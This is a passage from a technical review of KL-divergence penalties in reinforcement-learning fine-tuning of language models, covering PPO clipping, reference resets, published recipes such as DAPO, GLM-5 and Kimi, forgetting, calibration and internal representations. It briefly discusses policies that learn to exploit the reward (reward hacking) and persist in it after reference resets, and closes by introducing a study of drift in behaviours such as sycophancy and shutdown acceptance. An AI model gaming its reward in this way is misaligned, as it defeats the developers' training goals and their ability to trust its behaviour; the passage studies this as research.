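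*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) shows that a KL penalty towards the previous policy has exactly the same gradient as PPO's clipped objective if the penalty's coefficient varies from sample to sample. The coefficient jumps at the edge of the trust region. The two versions had indistinguishable training curves on five simulated control tasks. PPO with a reference penalty therefore has two KL-like restraints, one towards the previous policy (clipping) and one towards the reference model (the penalty).

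Limiting each update does not limit the total change. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system by ByteDance and university researchers, calculates that one update at the common setting $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 can raise a token's probability from 1% to 1.2%. If every later batch also favours the token, its probability can reach 1.44% after the second batch and 95% after the 25th. Counting all other tokens as a single alternative, no step is larger than 0.11 nats and the 25 steps add up to 0.25 nats, but the final policy is 4.2 nats from the first one. Each step is small because the previous policy already gave the token almost as much probability, while the original policy hardly ever produced it.

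In *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, He, Qu and colleagues say that penalizing divergence from the SFT model mitigates reward hacking, while clipping towards the current policy keeps updates stable. They argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the trade-off between the two, and combine them in one objective that reduces to a weighted supervised fine-tuning loss. They report better alignment results with this method than with RLHF.

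A KL penalty can also stabilise training. In controlled experiments, *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained models from scratch, so there was no earlier model to serve as a reference. It ran GRPO with a reverse KL penalty of 0.04 towards the policy that had sampled the answers. Without the penalty, the error rose during training when the only reward came at the end of a task. This is good evidence that a penalty can stop a batch of answers from pushing the policy too far, but the experiments cannot show whether a penalty preserves pretrained knowledge, because these models had none.

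### References that move during training

A reset returns the measured divergence to zero, which loosens the constraint. In the three-answer example from the previous section, suppose developers set β to 1, train until the policy reaches the optimum, make that policy the new reference, and repeat. Each period multiplies an answer's probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so after $n$ periods the multiplier is $\exp(nr/\beta)$. The resulting policy is the optimum for a single run with penalty β/n against the original reference.

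| Training periods | Answers A, B, C | KL from latest reference | KL from original reference | Equivalent fixed β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29, 0.29, 0.42 | 0.68 nats | 0.68 nats | 1 |
| 2 | 0.03, 0.08, 0.89 | 0.49 nats | 2.37 nats | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.002, 0.012, 0.986 | 0.08 nats | 2.89 nats | 0.33 |

Someone tracking only the divergence from the latest reference would see it shrink each period, even as the policy came close to always giving answer C. Real runs rarely reach the optimum before a reset, so the constraint loosens more slowly. With more frequent resets, the penalty acts more like a limit on each update, and if developers replace the reference after every batch, the reference is the previous policy.

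Resetting the reference to the current policy lets the policy keep improving when a fixed reference would limit further progress. But the new reference also has the current policy's faults. If the policy has already learned to exploit the reward, the exploit is probable under the new reference, so the penalty discourages unlearning it.

### Published recipes

*DAPO* dropped the reference penalty in March 2025. It trained the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B to write long chains of reasoning about mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for a wrong one. The paper argues that RLHF aims to change behaviour without moving far from the initial model, whereas a reasoning model may diverge a great deal in training, so the restriction is unnecessary. This is a reason to expect the penalty to hinder training, but it does not show that the model lost nothing worth keeping.

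*DAPO* kept clipping but raised the upper limit to 0.28, because the usual limit mostly held back improbable tokens and the sampled answers were becoming nearly identical. In the 1% example, the looser limit would let the probability reach 85% after 18 batches. The full system scored 50 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 30 for plain GRPO. The paper attributes the gain, step by step, to other changes, such as filtering out overlong answers and discarding prompts whose sampled answers were all right or all wrong, but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

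In a 2026 lecture, Lambert describes a wider trend away from the KL penalty among models that use tools over many steps. Lambert says that GLM-5's developers removed the penalty and that the Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. But Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), wrote in June 2026 that most open frontier pipelines, including DeepSeek's and Kimi's, do use a reverse-KL-style penalty or an equivalent term for each token. The developers' own reports mostly resolve the disagreement.

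For its reasoning stage, *GLM-5* (2026) starts from a variant of GRPO and removes the KL term "to accelerate RL improvement", which supports Lambert. It keeps clipping at 0.2 and 0.28 and adds a filter for a different kind of drift. Large training systems use one program to sample answers quickly and another to compute gradients, and the two can give the same token slightly different probabilities even with the same weights. The filter discards a token if one program gives it more than twice the probability that the other does. The report calls this limit of 2 β, but it is unrelated to the KL penalty's coefficient. The objective for the agentic stage, in which the model learns to write software and search the web, has no fixed reference either.

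A pull towards earlier models returns in GLM-5's last stage. Its developers had found that training for one goal after another can wear away skills from earlier stages. They therefore took the final checkpoints of the earlier stages as teachers, let the policy answer prompts from the teachers' own training sets, and gave each token the advantage

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

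This is the negative of the log-ratio normally used as the penalty, with a teacher as the reference and no other reward. Apart from the clipping and the filter, the update at each position follows the gradient that reduces the reverse KL from policy to teacher. The developers first trained without a penalty, then used the divergence to restore lost skills. This stage does not undo the drift from penalty-free training, because the teachers include models that had already drifted.

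The Kimi models come from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. For each sampled answer, the objective in *Kimi K2* (2025) minimises

$$\left(r(x,y) - \bar r(x) - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2$$

where $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of the answers to the same prompt and $\tau$ is a positive coefficient. The square is zero when the new policy has multiplied the answer's old probability by $\exp((r-\bar r)/\tau)$. That is the reward tilt again, with $\tau$ in place of β and the previous policy as the reference. To guard against forgetting, the developers added a separate loss on hand-picked examples.

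For each token, the objective in *Kimi K2.5* (2026) subtracts $\tau$ times the squared log-ratio between the new and previous policies. This squared log-ratio is twice the $k_2$ estimator. The objective also zeroes the gradient for any token whose log-ratio falls outside a fixed interval, regardless of the advantage's sign. The developers found this masking essential for stable training on long tasks that use tools.

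Golechha and colleagues are therefore right that Kimi's training contains a KL-style term, and Lambert is right that it has no fixed reference. Moonshot's term has a similar formula to a penalty with a fixed reference, but a different effect over a whole run. It makes each update smaller and lets the updates accumulate, as in the table above. It does not keep pulling the model back to its original way of writing, which is the effect on written reasoning that concerned Golechha and colleagues. The claim that *Kimi K3* (2026), a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, has no penalty rests on Lambert.

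DeepSeek is a better example of a developer that still uses the penalty. The DeepSeek-V3.2 report includes the corrected $k_3$ term described in the previous section. *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the coefficient for the earlier DeepSeek-R1 as 0.001 and also credits R1 with periodically resetting the reference. With a coefficient that small, a policy far from the reference loses little reward, and a reset removes even that small penalty. A developer can therefore report a KL penalty and still leave the policy free to move a long way.

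Outsiders do not know whether the closed laboratories use a penalty in their current models. Golechha and colleagues observe that early published work on PPO and on constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model with AI feedback, included one, but they know of no public account of present practice. *DAPO*, published in 2025, says that OpenAI's post on its reasoning model o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 concealed important training details, and reports that a plain GRPO run fell well short of DeepSeek's result. Most of what is publicly known about the penalty therefore concerns open-weight models, and Golechha and colleagues say it is hard to estimate how likely their own findings are to apply to production training.

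### Collapse late in training

Developers who set β to zero need another protection against training runs that start well and then deteriorate. Lambert reports a direct test of the penalty in TMax, a 2026 recipe he co-wrote for training agents that work in a computer terminal. A small KL penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and the final recipe uses β = 0. Instability increased when tasks took the model more than ten turns, and did not occur when they took fewer than five.

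Lambert's explanation is that long tasks make drift from the sampling policy the more urgent problem. The model may take more than twenty turns, and training may update it before it finishes an answer, so the tokens in one answer can come from several versions of the policy. Penalising divergence from the SFT model does not correct this mismatch. He sees the field moving to better trust regions, such as divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), which ignores tokens based on how much probability has moved between the sampling and training policies.

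PPO differs in that it clips by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. If a token rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, clipping restricts it because the ratio is 10, even though only 0.09 percentage points of probability have moved. A fall from 90% to 75% moves 15 percentage points but isn't restricted, since its ratio of 0.83 is within PPO's usual limits.

Some of Lambert's colleagues still use the penalty. He notes that open-instruct, an open training library, uses a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss. He also shows a run without the penalty (β = 0), in which a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model learned from verifiable rewards over about a million episodes. Its divergence from the reference rose and then fluctuated while the reward increased, a pattern he considers healthy.

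The *ARMOR* experiments test whether a penalty could fix a training run that is going wrong. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, with the penalty-free method from *DAPO*. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on the 2024 AIME peaked and then fell. Both the training reward and the test score measured whether answers were correct, so a flawed reward model cannot explain the gap. Huang and colleagues attribute it to solution patterns that worked on the training problems but not on new ones.

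They returned to the best checkpoint, made it the reference, and resumed training with four KL coefficients. The penalty delayed the decline at 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 but did not prevent it. At 1.0, accuracy was stable but stopped improving. They also tried the original pretrained model as the reference, and performance deteriorated quickly, which may well be because the penalty pulled the model towards a much weaker one. They had chosen the best checkpoint for their main runs to avoid this.

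Huang and colleagues blame the direction of the divergence. After 100 further steps, larger coefficients had sharply reduced the reverse KL, KL(policy, reference), but KL(reference, policy) had fallen much less. The policy was still producing answers that were likely under the reference, but it had stopped producing many others that the reference would have given. The reverse KL penalizes such losses only slightly. At the highest coefficient, the penalty restrained useful and harmful changes alike.

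This diagnosis fits the measurements, but the choice of estimator complicates it. The main experiments used $k_3$ in the loss, which on average follows the gradient of the forward KL and so should penalise lost answers. The decline also occurred with $k_2$, which has the correct reverse gradient, so the estimator alone cannot be the cause. Sampling probably explains why $k_3$ did no better. If the policy now gives an old solution once in ten thousand attempts, a batch will rarely contain it, and the penalty cannot raise the probability of an answer that was not sampled.

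*ARMOR* supplies those answers directly by adding, for each problem, one correct solution sampled from the reference to the group sampled from the policy. This alone stopped the collapse. Accuracy rose further when Huang and colleagues replaced the policy's probabilities in the clipped objective with a weighted mixture of the policy's and the reference's, which loosens the clipping limits for tokens that are likely under the reference. After 200 more steps, the 7-billion-parameter model's average score on three sets of competition problems had risen from 40.6% to 45.8%, and that of the newer Qwen3-8B-Base from 45.6% to 54.3%. The gains on the 2024 AIME probably overstate the method's benefit, because *ARMOR* also used that test to select the checkpoints. On the 2025 problems, the 7-billion-parameter model improved by a smaller margin, from 15.2% to 18.1%.

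Starting from a checkpoint that had already deteriorated also worked, though it led to a lower peak. Resetting the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave higher accuracy than never resetting it. These runs had no KL penalty, and the reference supplied solutions and a share of the mixture. The results support updating the model that provides the examples, but they don't show whether resets would have saved the runs in which the penalty failed.

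## Retention of knowledge and skills

Huang and colleagues' models eventually got worse at mathematics, the task they were trained on. Reinforcement learning can also damage skills unrelated to the training task, and developers hope the penalty will prevent this. An early test was InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on example answers, built a reward model from labelers' rankings, and then ran PPO with a per-token penalty for moving away from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. But even with the penalty, PPO lowered scores on several public language tests, a loss the researchers called an alignment tax.

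### Mixing in pretraining text

To recover the lost scores, the researchers added a third term to the objective:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

Here $z$ is a passage of the original pretraining text, and $\gamma$ sets the weight on the policy's ability to predict it. This method is called PPO-ptx, and the final InstructGPT models use it. The new term works in the forward direction because it averages over existing text, which includes ordinary text of all kinds.

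The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included a few worked examples. SQuADv2 and DROP test reading comprehension, and HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the most sensible continuation of a passage.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO with KL penalty | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
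| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Supervised fine-tuning lowered scores modestly, and PPO lowered them much more on the first three tests despite the KL penalty. PPO-ptx recovered most of the loss. It did less well on DROP without worked examples, where GPT-3 scored 27.5, the SFT model 15.8 and PPO-ptx 15.2. Most of that drop occurred during supervised fine-tuning, and a penalty for moving away from the SFT model does not reverse it.

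The researchers also tested whether a stronger KL penalty would have the same effect. Using the 1.3-billion-parameter model, they set $\gamma$ to zero, made pretrained GPT-3 the reference, and raised $\beta$ as far as 2.0, a hundred times its usual value. Scores on SQuADv2 and DROP never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Using the SFT model as the reference gave similar results. Setting $\gamma$ to 20 or more, in contrast, recovered both scores on the small model, and a single value of 27.8 worked well at every model size, though training took about twice as long.

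The likely reason is that the penalty applied only to the training prompts, and about 57% of the prompts in OpenAI's dataset asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming. A policy can match the reference closely on such requests and still change how it answers questions about a passage. The researchers concluded that the pretraining text was critical for keeping the model's abilities. They still needed the penalty to get good answers, since human ratings were poor at $\beta$ = 0 and $\beta$ = 2 and best at about 0.01 to 0.02.

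### Calibration

Pretraining also gives a model some ability to estimate how likely its answers are to be correct, which accuracy scores don't measure. A model is calibrated if about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct, and likewise at other levels of confidence.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's confidence by sampling many answers to each question and grouping those with the same meaning. If 70 of 100 samples amount to "Paris", the model is 70% confident in Paris. The study tested four families of models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four sets of questions. Pretrained models were reliably calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step before answering. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably calibrated with any of these styles of answer.

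Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration by starting from the pretraining loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a set of questions but right on only 60% of them. It could predict text better by giving its top answers to those questions slightly lower probability, so pretraining should teach it that correction. This works only if the model can predict from the question how confident it will be, which is harder if it must reason before answering. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind would help, but have only partial proofs that pretraining finds the corrections.

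Reward training replaces the prediction loss with a score that may not penalise overconfidence, and a KL penalty is a weak substitute for that loss. Suppose that, on some set of questions, the reference model gives its most likely answer 70% of the time, and that answer is correct for 70% of the questions. The reward doesn't depend on correctness, but is one point higher for the most likely answer. With $\beta$ = 0.5, the optimal policy gives that answer 95% of the time, though it is still correct for only 70% of the questions. The policy is badly overconfident, although its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.19 nats.

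Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, found that instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Olmo2 families were all less well calibrated than their pretrained versions. They also examined Olmo2 checkpoints from different stages of post-training and found that all the methods impaired calibration. They measured confidence as the average probability a model gave to an answer's tokens. On a set of trivia questions, the confidence of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct differed from its accuracy by 17 percentage points on average. When the pretrained model scored the same answers, the gap was 3 points. Both gaps were larger on a harder set, at 25 points for the pretrained model and 45 for the instruction-tuned model.

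*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that post-training still harms calibration even when it improves accuracy, partly because most benchmarks favour guessing by scoring "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. Instruction-tuned models are also overconfident when they assess their own answers, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) identifies this as a basic mechanism behind the miscalibration. These studies compare models before and after post-training without varying the KL coefficient, so they don't show how much calibration a stronger penalty would preserve.

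### Forgetting and distance from the original model

More recently, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) tested directly whether models that stay close to their starting distribution forget less. It trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, it compared supervised fine-tuning on correct examples with reinforcement learning that used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty.

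The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings and looked for the best trade-offs between the new task and old skills. The old skills were six benchmarks for the language models, including general knowledge, common sense and programming, and opening and closing drawers for the robot. Reinforcement learning improved the new task while old scores hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning also improved the new task but weakened the old skills, most severely in mathematics. Using a larger model did not remove this trade-off, which appeared on the chemistry questions at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

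To find out what predicts forgetting, the researchers needed a task small enough to run hundreds of times. They trained a small network to recognise items of clothing and to judge whether handwritten digits were odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even number, so the network could be right in many ways. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The table shows how well a curve fitted to each measure of change accounted for the forgetting, where an $R^2$ of 1 is a perfect fit.

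| Change between the original and the trained network | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| KL(reference, policy), the forward KL | 0.96 |
| KL(policy, reference), the reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between output distributions | 0.80 |
| Change in weights, three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, two measures | 0.52 to 0.55 |

Shenfeld and colleagues measured the divergences on the new task, the digits, so a developer could track them without data from old tasks. Forward KL predicted forgetting less well in the language models, with an $R^2$ of 0.71, which the researchers attributed to noise in their estimates.

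Forward KL predicted forgetting best, although the usual penalty is reverse KL. This makes sense because forward KL is more sensitive to answers the model stops giving. On the digits, the two directions predicted forgetting almost equally well, which is some support for penalising reverse KL. The fit reported for the language models covers only forward KL.

A correlation alone would not show that distance matters, so the researchers also changed the training examples. For the digits, they calculated which correct labels would keep the network closest to its starting point. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning produced the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as that network. Both results suggest that forgetting depends on the distribution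 the model learns, and that the algorithm matters mainly because it determines that distribution.

### Why on-policy training stays nearby

On-policy training means training on outputs that the current policy has sampled. Shenfeld and colleagues explain its effect with a result about filtering. Suppose someone samples answers from the reference and keeps only those in the set $S$ of correct answers. For any policy $q$ that always answers correctly,

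$$\mathrm{KL}(q, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid S)\big) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(S)$$

The last term is the same for every such policy, so the closest one is the reference restricted to its correct answers. The optimum of the penalised objective also approaches this policy as $\beta$ shrinks to zero.

Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer A 50% of the time, another correct answer B 10% of the time, and a wrong answer C 40% of the time. If the wrong answers are filtered out, A makes up 83% of the remaining answers and B 17%. A policy that matches this distribution has a KL divergence of 0.51 nats from the reference. If a supervised dataset contained only answer B, a policy that copied it would have a KL divergence of 2.30 nats.

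Reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 and 1 resembles repeated filtering. The policy samples answers, training makes the correct ones more likely, and the updated policy samples again. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, even without a KL penalty, this process leads to the policy closest to the starting one among those that always answer correctly. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally satisfy these conditions.

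The theorem also assumes that the policy fits the filtered answers almost exactly in each round, while real training takes small steps. If the policy has one adjustable score per answer and follows the gradient of the average reward, A's probability rises faster than B's because the policy samples A more often. By the time accuracy reaches 99%, the policy gives A 96% of the time and B only 3%. Its KL divergence from the reference is then 0.55 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.46 for that accuracy. The policy has therefore almost stopped giving one of its two correct answers while staying fairly close to the reference.

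To test whether on-policy sampling was responsible, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. Two used the policy's own samples and two used fixed examples. In each pair, one method trained only on correct answers and the other also trained on wrong ones. At the same accuracy, models trained on their own samples forgot less and moved less far from the starting model, and training on wrong answers made little difference.

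### Training with and without the penalty

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, tested the penalty itself. They trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to follow precise instructions, answer exam questions, or reach a target number with arithmetic. After training a model on one task, they tested it on the other two, on competition mathematics, and on two sets of safety prompts. Supervised fine-tuning on a larger model's answers raised the exam score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 11.1 points but lowered its average on the other tests by 38.5 points. GRPO with a KL coefficient of 0.05 raised the exam score by 14.6 points with no loss on the other tests.

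Setting the KL coefficient to zero left the balance between learning and forgetting about the same on every task and model except the instruction-tuned Llama models, which were also the ones that forgot most under GRPO. Even with the penalty, the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost 3.4 points on other tasks. A simpler algorithm without GRPO's method of computing advantages also kept forgetting low, though the model learned less.

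Their experiments with supervised fine-tuning suggest that sampling is the cause. When the model trained on correct answers it had generated once, before training began, forgetting was severe. When it instead generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it forgot little or nothing and learned about as much as it did from the larger model's answers, or more. Supervised fine-tuning on answers saved from a GRPO run caused only slightly more forgetting than GRPO itself.

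The severe forgetting in the first of these experiments is surprising, because the model was trained on its own correct answers, which are samples from the always-correct distribution nearest to the initial model. Chen and colleagues drew only five samples per prompt and discarded the wrong ones. The model may have fitted the remaining answers too closely, which fresh samples would have corrected. On the exam questions, this training left the smallest Llama model 39 nats from its starting point, measured by forward KL, compared with 4 nats after GRPO.

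Chen and colleagues found a weaker link between KL and forgetting than Shenfeld and colleagues had. Across their models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, which would explain about 27% of the variation in a straight-line fit. GRPO always had the smallest divergence and the least forgetting. But in four of six comparisons between two kinds of supervised fine-tuning, the model with the larger divergence forgot less. Models also didn't always forget when their divergence was large. After GRPO on the arithmetic task, the smallest Llama had a divergence of 71 nats from its starting point, and its scores on other tasks had improved slightly.

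The two studies support the idea that staying close to the reference model helps a model retain its skills, but they suggest that this closeness comes mostly from on-policy sampling. The KL penalty added little in these tests, though it was also weak. At a coefficient of 0.05, a policy 2.6 nats from the reference loses only 0.13 in reward, while a correct answer adds 1. We therefore can't infer from these tests what a penalty would do in a run where an unpenalised policy would move much further.

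### Where on-policy training still forgets

InstructGPT's PPO runs used on-policy sampling and a KL penalty, yet they scored 14 points lower on SQuADv2 than the SFT model. One difference from the later studies is the reward. When every correct answer gets a reward of 1 and every wrong one gets 0, a policy that is always right can't increase its reward by changing further. A reward model gives graded scores, so there may always be a slightly higher-scoring answer further from the starting model's distribution. In that case, on-policy sampling can slow the drift, but a penalty determines where it stops, at least on the training prompts.

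The model can also forget when the new task is too far from what it already does. Chen and colleagues simulated this with a policy made of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. They trained it by minimizing either forward KL to the desired distribution, as in supervised fine-tuning, or reverse KL, as in reinforcement learning. With reverse KL, the new-task curve moved to its target and left the old one almost intact, but the old curve began to degrade too when the target was further away. When the policy was a single curve covering both, it forgot slightly more with reverse KL, losing 0.70 of its overlap with the old knowledge, compared with 0.64 for forward KL.

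The length of training matters as well. OpenAI's researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO-ptx model for 512,000 episodes, twice the usual number. Its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's and ended slightly below them, even though training included a KL penalty and pretraining text. By comparison, Chen and colleagues normally made two passes through at most 13,000 prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues say the link between KL and forgetting is untested at the largest scales.

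Large training runs that sample answers from an older copy of the policy are not fully on-policy. The experiments that used fresh answers at each pass suggest some delay is harmless, but Shenfeld and colleagues did not study reinforcement learning on answers from older policies.

A low score after training does not always mean that the knowledge is gone. After supervised fine-tuning on the arithmetic task, the 8-billion-parameter Llama's win rate against GPT-4 on a conversation test fell from 41.6% to zero, while after GRPO it was 42.0%. A model that has learned to answer everything in the style of an arithmetic exercise would do badly at conversation even if it still had the knowledge. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining restored lost skills.

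Developers who want to protect particular skills often train the model on them directly. InstructGPT used pretraining text for this, Kimi K2 used hand-picked examples, and GLM-5 used teacher checkpoints. Unlike a KL penalty on the new task's prompts, these methods train the model on the material it might forget.

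## Similar outputs and similar internal representations

Pretraining text, worked examples and teacher checkpoints protect the skills that developers thought to include. The hope is that the KL penalty protects more, because a policy that stays close to its reference should also keep its world model (its internal representation of how things are) and the behaviour that depends on it. The argument has four steps.

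1. Predicting text well requires internal representations of what the text is about.
2. A small KL divergence means that policy and reference give nearly the same outputs on the training prompts.
3. Two models with nearly the same outputs on those prompts have nearly the same internal representations.
4. A model that keeps its representations also behaves as before on other prompts.

A KL divergence between two models guarantees that their outputs are similar only if it is very small. There are counterexamples to the claims that models with similar outputs have similar internal representations, and that models with similar internal representations behave similarly elsewhere. At best, these claims describe what training usually does.

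### What text prediction teaches

Keeping track of who was in the house can help a model predict the last page of a detective story. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) cite experiments in which researchers found, and could control, world models inside sequence models. Their own example is a simpler property, toxicity, in the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 medium. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal state, to separate toxic comments from others. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, although GPT-2 had been trained only to predict text.

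A probe can detect information that the model never uses. To test whether GPT-2 used what the probe detected, Lee and colleagues subtracted the probe's direction from the model's internal state as it generated text. The text's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.245, so the model was using something along that direction.

Pretraining favours whatever lowers the average prediction error, including rough statistical shortcuts, so predicting text well does not strictly require a world model. Much of the training text is also wrong or abusive, so a good predictor has to represent common misconceptions and insults as well as facts. If the KL penalty preserves the world model, it also preserves the shortcuts, misconceptions and insults.

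### What a small divergence covers

By Pinsker's inequality, the two models' probabilities for any set of answers differ by at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. At 0.02 nats, no kind of answer can become more than 10 percentage points more or less common. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, which rules nothing out. The inequality therefore gives no useful limit for a whole-answer budget like the 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues used.

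Even a tiny divergence covers only the training prompts and the text that the policy itself writes in reply. It is easy to construct two models that agree perfectly there and disagree elsewhere. Suppose a model judges whether statements are true. Internally it computes $h$, which is +1 for a statement that is true according to its world model and −1 for a false one, and $u$, which is 1 if the prompt is in Welsh and 0 otherwise. The reference accepts a statement with probability $\sigma(4h)$, which is 98% for true statements and 2% for false ones. The policy has one extra neuron:

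$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\big(4h - 16\max(0,\, h + u - 1.5)\big)$$

If every training prompt is in English, $u$ is always 0, so the neuron outputs zero and the two models agree exactly. The divergence and the penalty are then both zero, however large $\beta$ is. For a true statement in Welsh, the neuron's output is 0.5 and the policy accepts the statement only 2% of the time. The divergence on that prompt is 3.86 nats, but the penalty never includes it because all the training prompts are in English.

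The policy's world model is intact. Both models compute the same $h$ and $u$, and a probe for truth would work equally well on either. The policy's behaviour still changed because it uses $h$ differently.

Two models can give the same outputs without having similar internal representations. Suppose one model adds numbers by carrying digits, and another has memorised every sum in the training prompts. They give the same answers on those prompts but different answers on new sums.

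The penalty cannot rule out models like these, but that does not mean training would produce them. Reward on English prompts would not create the Welsh neuron, for example, because changing its weights has no effect on any English answer. Spillover is the more realistic danger. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that raises reward on one prompt also changes the outputs on prompts that the run never samples. No penalty opposes these changes.

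### Which weights change

One way to defend the step from outputs to internals is to show that a small divergence forces a small change in the weights. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, prove a result of this kind for a single update. For a small weight change $\Delta$, the divergence between the old and new policies is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^{\top} F \Delta$. Here $F$ is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the output probabilities respond to a change of the weights in each direction. If the divergence is at most $K$ and the response is at least $\mu$ in every direction the update can take, then

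$$\lVert \Delta \rVert \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

to a good approximation. With $K$ = 0.01 and $\mu$ = 1, the weights can move by at most 0.14. With $\mu$ equal to one millionth, the limit is 141. The outgoing weight of the Welsh neuron has no effect on English answers, so its Fisher information on the training prompts is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. The assumption about $\mu$ leaves out exactly the changes that the penalty cannot detect.

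Zhu and colleagues also made models with identical outputs and different weights. They rotated or permuted parts of two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing the function it computes, and then trained it by reinforcement learning. Ordinary training runs from the same model tend to change the same weights. This overlap fell to chance in the altered layers but stayed high in the untouched ones, so identical outputs didn't ensure that later training would change the same weights. This is a weak counterexample to the idea that models with identical outputs have the same world model, because a rotated layer holds the same information in different coordinates.

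Reinforcement learning seems to leave most of a model's weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found that 68.5% to 96% of the weights had not changed. After supervised fine-tuning, only 6% to 15% were unchanged. The weights that reinforcement learning changed were spread over nearly all parts of the network. When the researchers repeated two of the runs and trained only those weights, they got almost the same model each time.

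They then looked for the cause, and the table gives the comparisons that bear on the penalty.

| Training | Model | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a KL penalty | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 69.8% |
| GRPO without a KL penalty | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 68.8% |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 91.2% |
| SFT on other answers | Llama-3.1-8B | about 7% |
| DPO after SFT on the same data | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.4% |
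| DPO without that preparation | Zephyr-7B | about 7% |

Removing the penalty made almost no difference, but whether the training data resembled the policy's own output had a very large effect, even between two DPO runs that both had a reference model built into the loss. The models differ between rows, which confounds the comparison, but the result agrees with the experiments on forgetting, where most of the protection came from on-policy sampling.

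Part of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in a format called bfloat16, in which neighbouring numbers are roughly half a percent apart, so rounding erases smaller updates. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, and they note that Shenfeld and colleagues saw the same when they stored weights more precisely. But the changes still followed a pattern. Reinforcement learning largely left unchanged the weights that matter most to the dominant directions of each weight matrix, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed them and rotated those directions. Zhu and colleagues attribute this pattern to small on-policy steps, which clipping keeps small even without a KL penalty ($\beta$ = 0).

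None of this measures representations directly, and the size of the weight change had already proved a poor predictor of forgetting.

### Drift in behaviour and in representations

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured both the outputs and the internal representations of the same models. They trained four instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, on mathematics or programming. They then tested 15 kinds of behaviour unrelated to either task, including refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, sycophancy and willingness to accept shutdown.

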